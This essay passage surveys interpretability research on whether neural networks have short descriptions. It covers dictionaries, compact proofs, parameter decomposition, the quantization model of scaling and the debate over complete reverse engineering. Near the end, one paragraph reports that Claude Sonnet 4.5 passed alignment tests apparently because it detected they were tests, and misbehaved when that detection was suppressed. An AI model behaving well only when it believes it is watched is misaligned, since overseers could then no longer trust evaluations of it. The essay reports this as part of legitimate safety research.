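Ayonrinde and colleagues mainly use description length to choose between dictionaries. They set an error limit, train several autoencoders that stay within it, and round the feature strengths as coarsely as it permits. They then choose the autoencoder whose feature strengths take the fewest bits to encode, given how often each value occurs.

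On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, narrow dictionaries with many active features learned small fragments of digits, while wide ones with few active features learned shapes close to whole digits. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Most people would also find this the natural way to describe the digits.

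Minimising description length can also limit feature splitting. Suppose features A and B are each present in 10% of inputs, independently of each other. A dictionary can have one feature for A and one for B, or it can have three, for A alone, B alone and both together. Splitting always lowers the average number of active features, here from 0.20 to 0.19, so a sparsity penalty favours it. But stating which features are active takes 0.94 bits per input without splitting and 0.95 with it. If A and B occur together in 8% of inputs instead of 1%, splitting reduces this to 0.69 bits, which justifies a separate feature for the combination.

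However, this way of choosing a dictionary ignores the size of the decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat that size as fixed and, with enough data, negligible, so doubling the width of a dictionary adds only one bit to the name of each active feature. That is sensible for describing activations, but we can't use it to determine whether the library is shorter than the network.

### Proofs that use an explanation

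Another way to test whether an explanation shortens anything is to use it in a proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each of the 151 models has one attention head and no MLP. They were trained with different seeds and averaged 99.92% accuracy over all possible inputs.

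The models use a simple method. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, and it copies whatever it attends to. It attends from the last number in the sequence, but the value of that number has almost no effect on where it attends. A table of the head's scores for every pair of numbers has one dominant pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next.

Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the weights and an argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. Since the argument is short, Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model.

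A much shorter proof uses the structure of a one-head transformer to check the model only on sequences that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other number. If the model is right on every such sequence made from a given input, it must also be right on that input. This proof takes about four million times fewer operations.

Still shorter proofs use the fact that attention depends on the size of a number. For example, they treat all sufficiently small numbers as one case and assume the worst about them. Gross and colleagues tried 100 variants of these shorter proofs. They also estimated how many free values each proof leaves to read off the model, assuming that the explanation behind it is correct. They round these estimates and the operation counts to the nearest power of two:

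| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed | Unexplained values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check simple sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also group small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

Proofs that used more understanding of the model were generally shorter. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was better when the explanation fit the model more closely, meaning that the model's attention scores came closer to the single dominant pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a way to assess how accurate and simple an explanation is, whatever method produced it.

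The last column is less encouraging for compression. The 2³⁰ values for the longest proof are a list of the model's 64 scores on every input. An explanation that leaves 2¹³ values is about 130,000 times shorter than this list, but the model has only 8,320 weights, which is also about 2¹³. The explanation in the table with the fewest unexplained values leaves about half as many values as the model has weights, but its guarantee is lower by almost a third. The guarantee falls because the proofs assume that whatever remains unexplained does as much harm as possible, while the models' actual accuracy stays the same.

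Worst-case assumptions become a serious problem when errors combine. Gross and colleagues could replace the full table of attention scores with its dominant pattern with only a small error. But the table is a product of several matrices. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the resulting proof guaranteed almost nothing. The errors mostly don't add up in the real model, but the researchers know of no way to show this without multiplying out the matrices.

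"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" suggests that there may often be no short, readable reason why small errors fail to accumulate across a network's layers. If so, a short description can be accurate in practice while any proof of its accuracy has to be long. The paper proposes estimating typical behaviour instead of proving worst-case guarantees, which might avoid some of this length. The researchers also could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, because they didn't understand how the attention head fits copies of 64 numbers into 32 dimensions.

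### Dividing the weights into parts

Dictionaries describe activations, so it isn't surprising that they are a poor way to shorten a list of weights. Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write a network's weights as a sum

weights ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

where each component P has a value for every weight in the network, though most of these values can be zero. The knowledge that the sky is blue, for instance, might be one component with nonzero values in several layers.

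The method trains components to add up to the original weights. To make only a few of them necessary for any one input, it estimates how much each component affects the output, adds up only the most influential ones, and trains this partial network to give the same output as the original. To keep each component as simple as possible, it penalises those that use many directions or many layers. Together, these goals approximate finding the shortest description of the weights needed for each input.

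Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy models with known mechanisms. One stored more features than it had neurons, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and a third spread such functions over more than one layer. The method recovered the right components with small errors in all three. A related approach in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) divided another toy model into ten parts, one for each input feature, with a reconstruction loss of 6.4%. These results show that the methods can find separate mechanisms when they exist, but not that a language model has such mechanisms.

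The original method is also very expensive, because every component is as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced smaller pieces. Each belongs to one weight matrix and is the product of a column of numbers and a row of numbers. A piece of a matrix with m rows and n columns therefore takes only m + n numbers. A list of such pieces is shorter than the matrix if

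number of pieces < m n / (m + n)

For a matrix of 768 by 768 weights, the limit is 384 pieces. For one of 768 by 3,072, it is 614.

### Ten thousand pieces of a language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied an improved version to a whole language model, apart from the matrix that translates between tokens and activations. The model has four layers and 67 million weights. A separate network looks at the model's activations and gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token. The method then multiplies the piece by

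m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is another number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the piece stays intact whatever r is. If g is 0, the piece can be present, absent or anything in between. Training chooses r at random in some cases and, in others, searches for the values of r that do the most damage. In both cases, the model's predictions should stay the same. Further terms in the objective penalise giving importance to many pieces at once, relying on the same piece very often, and leaving much of the original weights out of the sum.

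The search for damaging values keeps the method from building a lookup table. Without it, training could create a separate piece for every text and mark only that piece as important when the text appears. Those pieces would reproduce the model's answers but reveal nothing about how it works. With the search, the pieces for other texts can also be switched on at any time, and they would interfere with the answer.

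This seems to have worked, at least partly. When Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. The stable count is some evidence that the length of the parts list reflects the network and not the researchers' settings.

The main decomposition had room for 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use, and on average 205 had some importance for a given token. How well the model predicted text depended on what the researchers did with the other pieces:

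| Pieces included | Loss | Training compute for equal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Less important ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

When the model runs with only the pieces that matter for each token, the typical probability of the correct token is about a fifth lower than in the original model. The original performed about that well after 12% of its training compute. This is close to the 10% for the dictionary that replaced one layer of GPT-4, though Bushnaq and colleagues replaced nearly all of their model. They caution that the measure is hard to compare across models.

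### Counting the pieces

The published figures don't settle whether these pieces take fewer numbers to describe than the original weights. Bushnaq and colleagues divided matrices containing 28.3 million weights. Each piece takes 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in an MLP matrix. The 10,000 pieces in use therefore take between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on how many belong to each kind of matrix, which is between about half the number of weights and about a third more than it.

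The answer is more exact for the second layer. Its four attention matrices have 15, 48, 226 and 97 pieces in use, all below the limit of 384. Its two MLP matrices share another 462. Together, these pieces contain 2.4 million numbers, about a third as many as the layer's 7.1 million weights. This is the best evidence so far that a readable list of parts can be shorter than the weights it describes. But the other three layers each have far more pieces in use, and a model that uses only these pieces may predict text less well than the original.

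The saving for the whole network is smaller because the matrix that Bushnaq and colleagues left out holds 38.6 million weights, or 58% of the total. If they could describe every layer with a third as many numbers as it has weights, the description of the whole network would still be 72% of its original length.

This count also leaves out the network that determines which pieces are important. Its published dimensions imply that it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Adding all the pieces together doesn't require this network, but identifying which ones matter for a new text requires either it or some simpler rule.

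The 205 pieces that are important for a single token hold between 1% and 3% of the numbers in the matrices they come from. As with dictionaries, the description of one input becomes much shorter, but that of the whole network becomes only a little shorter or perhaps longer.

### Whether the short accounts add up

Short accounts of single tokens could still be combined into a short account of the network, but only if the pieces that matter for one text don't disturb the model's answer on another. Bushnaq and colleagues tested how far this holds by searching for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces. They measured the harm by how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, where zero means no change. The predictions moved by 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Combinations that the method treats as harmless can therefore do a lot of harm.

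They argue that perfect robustness would be the wrong goal. If a network stores many mechanisms in overlapping directions, each unused one adds a little noise, and the noise mostly cancels. An adversary could remove every piece whose noise points one way and keep the rest, so that the noise adds up. Someone editing a model is unlikely to choose such a combination by accident. The argument is reasonable, but it leaves the same difficulty that Gross and colleagues met. The short description works because small effects cancel, and it doesn't explain why they cancel.

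Editing the pieces can change the model in some predictable ways. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece that helps the model complete emoticons, and edited it so that the model would add the letter "o". The edit worked, but it had some side effects on other text, more than a conventional method that trained a small set of extra weights on 947 examples. The researchers say they deliberately picked an easy case. Even so, they used their understanding of the old weights to work out new ones that changed what the model does, which is a small step towards meeting the test that Lillicrap and Kording set.

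A list of the pieces that matter also leaves out what they do together. The pieces combine at nonlinear neurons, so their joint effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they minimise the description length of the weights used on each input only as a proxy for the description length of the computation itself. They say they lack a general measure of how simple a piece of computation is.

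### Larger models need longer lists

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, extended parameter decomposition to larger models. They tied each piece of a matrix to a feature of the activations, so that the piece is present only when the feature is active. They trained the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output directly, rather than judging each piece by its effect on the model's final answer many layers later. They compared their method with that of Bushnaq and colleagues on one matrix in each of three models. In a separate experiment, they linked pieces from several layers to trace the name circuit that Wang and colleagues had found.

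They tested whether the pieces were readable by showing a language model four examples on which a piece was active and one on which a different piece was active. In Gemma-2-2B, the language model found the odd one out 62% of the time for their method and 20% of the time for Bushnaq and colleagues' method, which is no better than guessing. However, Bushnaq and colleagues designed their method for whole networks and got much better scores on their own model.

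For one matrix in GPT-2 Small, Cao and colleagues used 24,576 of the new pieces, which hold 94 million numbers, about 40 times as many as the 2.4 million weights in the matrix. On average, only 32 pieces are active on each token, and they hold about 5% as many numbers as the matrix. Cao and colleagues also dropped the requirement that the pieces add up to the original weights, because enforcing it and the related ablation tests had mixed or negative effects. Their pieces describe what the matrix does to the activations it usually receives, but may not describe what it would do to unusual ones.

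### Networks designed to be short

Researchers can also shrink a network before trying to explain it. Pruning deletes weights, and distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one, but neither explains how the smaller network works.

Training a transformer so that most of its weights are zero might make it both shorter to describe and easier to understand, because each neuron then has few connections to trace. Suppose one weight in a hundred is nonzero and each nonzero weight takes 16 bits. Stating which weights are nonzero takes about 0.08 bits per weight, counting the zeros, and stating their values takes another 0.16. The total of 0.24 bits is about 1.5% of the 16 bits per weight in an ordinary network.

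That comparison overstates the savings if the sparse network performs worse. Forcing weights to zero restricts what a network of a given size can compute, so the sparse network may need to be larger to perform as well. If it needed ten times as many weights, including those set to zero, describing it would take about 15% as many bits as describing the ordinary network.

A sparse network's zero weights would come from a constraint that ordinary training doesn't impose. If the sparse network performed as well as an ordinary one, that would show that the task doesn't require a long list of weights, but not that the ordinary network has a short description, because the two could do the same task in different ways. Before concluding that it does, researchers would have to match the parts of the sparse network to parts of the ordinary one and then count what remained unmatched.

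## How much each further part adds

Researchers usually find a network's most heavily used parts first, because those affect the most examples. If use falls off quickly across the remaining parts, a short catalogue can explain most of what the network does. If it falls off slowly, as in the heavy tail of rules that Lillicrap and Kording expect for Go, even a long catalogue leaves much of the network's behavior unexplained.

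### Estimating the remainder

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu et al., 2023) proposes a way to estimate what remains. It supposes that networks learn discrete skills, or quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. A skill might be retrieving a fact or carrying out an algorithm. In this model, networks learn the most useful skills first, and larger networks learn more skills in the same order.

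Michaud and colleagues number the skills from the most used to the least used, and assume that the k-th skill helps with a share of predictions

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

The positive number α sets how quickly use falls off, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over every k, which makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that each prediction needs exactly one skill, and that learning this skill lowers the loss on that prediction from b to a. A network with the first n skills then has an average loss of

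L_n = a + (b − a) (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

We can approximate the sum of k^−(α+1) beyond n by the area under the same curve, which is n^−α / α. This gives

L_n − a ≈ (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

The remaining loss therefore falls as n^−α, so halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as many skills. For example, that is 4 times as many if α is 0.5 and 1,024 times as many if α is 0.1. To cover 90% of predictions, a network would need about 60 skills in the first case and about 5.7 billion in the second.

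To measure α, Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill uses the same number of weights. The number of skills then grows in proportion to network size, so loss should fall with size with the same exponent α. They measured an exponent of 0.083 for six models in the Pythia family, leaving out a seventh, larger model that didn't fit the curve. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) quotes two other values for language models, 0.07 from Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022).

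| α | Origin | Parts needed to halve the remainder | Remainder removed by doubling the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Illustration | 4 times as many | 29% |
| 0.34 | Hoffmann and colleagues | about 8 times | 21% |
| 0.1 | Illustration | about 1,000 times | 7% |
| 0.083 | Pythia | about 4,200 times | 6% |
| 0.07 | Kaplan and colleagues | about 20,000 times | 5% |

The measured values differ partly because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a separate constant for the loss that no model can remove, and Kaplan and colleagues didn't. Some loss always remains because no model can predict every next word. Including the constant can change the exponent a lot. For example, with an exponent of 0.083 and no constant, ten times as many weights would lower a loss of 2.5 to 2.065. If 1.7 of that loss can't be removed, the removable part falls from 0.8 to 0.365, which is an exponent of 0.34.

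The derivation concerns the loss above the floor, so the higher value is probably closer to what we need. Finding eight times as many parts is still a lot of work, but far less than finding thousands of times as many.

### Why explained behaviour runs ahead of explained weights

A trained network has learned only a finite number of skills, so explaining it doesn't require the whole endless list. Suppose that a network has learned a million skills and that we have catalogued the most used ones. The formula shows how much of the network's improvement in loss those skills account for, compared with a network that has no skills:

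| Skills in the catalogue | Share of the weights | Improvement explained if α = 0.5 | Improvement explained if α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 97.7% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 99.3% | 82% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 99.8% | 92% |

The numbers are again illustrative, but the gap between the share of behaviour explained and the share of weights described doesn't depend on the exact exponent. If rare skills take up as many weights as common ones, a catalogue can explain 92% of the improvement and still leave 90% of the weights undescribed. The full description would then be at least 90% as long as the original.

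A steep falloff in how much each further part adds helps researchers who want to explain most of what a network does, but it doesn't shorten the description of the rarely used weights. Those weights compress only if the rare skills they support resemble one another or share features or circuits.

### Whether skills are discrete

Michaud and colleagues first tested their model on an artificial task that satisfies its assumptions. Each input names one of 500 subtasks and includes a string of 100 bits. For each subtask, the network must determine whether three particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks are much more common than others, with α = 0.4.

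During training, the loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that discrete skills can produce a smooth curve, but not that they do so in language models. Even on this task, the loss fell faster over training than the theory predicts, with an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.29, because rare subtasks took less extra time to learn than expected.

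Michaud and colleagues found that the Pythia models' loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at a particular model size, while on most tokens it fell at several sizes. They suggest that tokens of the second kind depend on several skills, but a process with no discrete skills would produce much the same pattern. They had only one training run per model size, so some of the abrupt drops could be noise. They think their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

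"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also tried to find a language model's individual skills by grouping tokens according to how each one would change the model's weights in training. If two tokens would change the weights in similar ways, the model may be using the same mechanism to predict both. The method was applied to 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing a numbered sequence.

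If the groups are skills, their sizes should fall off with a slope of −(1 + α), or −1.08 for Pythia. The measured slope was about −1.24. Michaud and colleagues regard this as consistent, since they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. On the artificial task, the same method gave −1.1 when the true slope was −1.4. But a slope of −1.24 would mean α is 0.24, and halving the remainder would then take about 18 times as many skills, rather than 4,200 times as many. The measurement is therefore too imprecise to determine how long the catalogue has to be. It also leaves out tokens that a model can predict by induction, because these were so common and the method grouped them poorly.

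Later evidence is mixed. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. However, *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually build internal features before suddenly mastering a task. A sudden improvement in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a part appeared in the weights all at once.

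*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. The paper proposes an alternative "domino" model, in which the time needed to learn a skill depends differently on how common the skill is. For Pythia, however, the quantization model overestimates how fast loss falls. It predicts a training exponent of 0.077, while Michaud and colleagues measured 0.037 to 0.06.

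Researchers still find the model useful. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends it with a formula in which model size and the amount of unique text jointly limit how many skills a network learns. The original model treats these as separate limits, although in practice more of one can partly make up for less of the other. The extension still assumes, without testing, that skills are discrete.

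An estimate of the remainder depends more on how quickly the contributions of further parts fall off than on whether the parts are discrete, because a smooth process with the same falloff leaves the same loss. Discreteness matters more when compiling a parts list, because only separate parts can be counted.

### What larger dictionaries add

The falloff can also be studied with dictionaries of features. Engels and colleagues describe work by Templeton and colleagues (2024) on features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods in Claude 3 Sonnet. How often a concept occurs predicts whether a dictionary of a given size has a feature for it. The model can list every London borough, but its largest dictionary, with 34 million features, seems to have features for only about 60% of them.

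Michaud, Gorton and McGrath show that this is what the quantization model would predict if features were skills. Suppose that each feature is either present at full strength or absent, and that one dictionary entry is enough to represent it. The best dictionary with N entries then contains the N most common features, and its error falls as N^−α. To capture a concept that is ten times rarer, the dictionary has to grow by a factor of

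10^(1/(1+α))

This is 4.6 if α is 0.5 and 8.1 if α is 0.1.

Real dictionaries fall short of this prediction because their error seems to level off above zero, and because feature splitting uses up some of the new entries.

Families of features that vary continuously could make this worse. Curves at different angles, for instance, can form a circle in the activations, with no natural boundary between angles. When Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained autoencoders on points from a circle, the autoencoders kept lowering their loss by covering the circle with more and more entries, each active on a smaller arc. A dictionary might therefore use new entries for a common circle instead of for rare features.

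They work out when this happens by supposing that n entries reduce the loss on any one family as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If β is smaller than α, common families absorb more and more of the entries, and the number found grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary a hundred times larger finds only about 25 times as many features. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features, because a single curved feature, the most common one, absorbed nearly all the remaining entries.

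It isn't clear whether real dictionaries behave this way. On artificial spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05. But when Michaud, Gorton and McGrath varied the feature's strength as well as its direction, which they consider more realistic, adding entries stopped helping the autoencoders after about two per dimension.

If many dictionary entries covered one curved family, their directions should be nearly parallel. Dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B have few nearly parallel entries. A dictionary for mixed3b, the InceptionV1 layer with the curve detectors, has many more, though some may be duplicates.

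Michaud, Gorton and McGrath also tried to estimate α from how often the entries in two Gemma dictionaries are active. They measured slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, from which they inferred an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their formula is −(1 + α), which would make α negative. The falloff probably becomes steeper beyond the range they measured, or the entries don't correspond one to one with features. In either case, we can't determine α from these slopes. If α is as low as 0.083, curved families hardly matter, because a dictionary 100 times larger would still find about 87 times as many features even with β = 0.05.

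### Facts and the mechanisms that retrieve them

Michaud and colleagues count both a module that retrieves one fact and a module that carries out an algorithm as skills, but the two are very different for compression. To name the capital of Kenya, a model needs the stored pair "Kenya, Nairobi" and some machinery to find the country in the question and produce the matching city. The same machinery could work for every country, but knowing one capital doesn't help you work out another.

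Suppose that the machinery takes M bits to describe and that there are F facts of b bits each. The total length is

separate machinery for each fact: F (M + b)

shared machinery: M + F b

If the machinery takes a million bits and each of 100,000 facts takes 20, describing the machinery once instead of once for every fact reduces the total from about 100 billion bits to 3 million, two thirds of which are facts. With 10 million facts, the total is 201 million bits, and the machinery is about half a per cent of that. Once a network shares its machinery, learning more about that machinery can hardly shorten the description further.

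GPT-2 Medium uses some of the same word-copying attention heads to name capitals and to choose the right name in a sentence, which is some evidence that different tasks share components. This overlap doesn't show where the model stores the capitals or how many weights each one takes.

The weights that store facts may be compressible even if the facts themselves are not. If a network used ten 16-bit weights for each fact that takes 20 bits to state, a plain list of the facts would be an eighth as long as the weights. Some facts also follow partial rules. For example, a country's capital is often its largest city, so a list could give that rule and then the exceptions. But to replace the weights, the description must also include a way to use the list as the network does, for example to answer the same question when it is worded differently.

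The kind of rare skill therefore matters as much as the number. If most rare skills are facts, a complete account could be a manageable set of mechanisms plus a very long table. Someone who understood the mechanisms and could look up the entries would understand a great deal. If most are separate rules of thumb, each with its own machinery, researchers would have to study them one by one.

### The dispute over complete reverse engineering

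In a guest commentary for AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) argue that networks are complex systems that researchers can't reduce to simple mechanisms. They note that meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and that people often can't explain why they chose one parking space over another. They also cite a study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. After months of work, researchers identified components involved in one task, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from broad patterns of activity across many neurons.

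The illustrative numbers support their doubts about very short explanations. With α = 0.1, the 1,000 most used skills out of a million leave 31% of the improvement unexplained. But their alternative, a description in terms of a few broad patterns, would probably also miss many of the rare cases, which they argue are often where the risks lie.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had dropped complete reverse engineering as its main aim. The team thinks networks have some legible structure behind their most important behaviour, and "a long tail of increasingly messy and arcane heuristics". Interpretability has succeeded mostly with the legible structure. The team adds that larger dictionaries capture concepts that smaller ones had left in their reconstruction error, so the error isn't just interference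 between overlapping features. We would expect roughly this if use falls off slowly and many rare skills are rules of thumb.

The team now judges methods by whether they help with specific tasks. Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that behaved perfectly in alignment tests, apparently because it detected that they were tests. Researchers at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with this detection. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They learned something important while explaining almost none of the weights, so the method's success is little evidence about whether a complete description would be short.

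Leo Gao, who led the study of GPT-4's dictionaries, defends the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He argues that a full understanding is more likely to carry over to future systems and to reveal when a safety method will stop working. He also cites progress in making circuits smaller. The 2022 circuit for choosing the right name has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. In transformers trained to have mostly zero weights, his team explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

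That reduction is impressive, but it applies to the size of one circuit, not the number of circuits in a network. Gao acknowledges that his team trained new models instead of explaining existing ones, and that randomly chosen neurons are much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. He also says that every current method still scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. He hopes that studying small models thoroughly will reveal recurring motifs that make larger ones easier to explain. If the rare skills in large models are variations on those motifs, this could work even if α is small.

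According to one reply to Gao's post, people can never fully understand AI systems because the world is very detailed and the systems inherit much of that detail. Looking up only the details relevant to one question doesn't fully solve this, because someone would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. The objection is strong against claims of certainty but weaker against a long, searchable account of the network that is usually right.

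*Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) notes that not all dictionary features are interpretable. It suggests that researchers may need different basic units, or may do better to question and edit models in ordinary language. In the same year, however, Bushnaq and colleagues divided most of a small language model into about 10,000 pieces. Repeating that count on larger models would test a central assumption of the quantization model, that the number of pieces grows in proportion to the number of weights.
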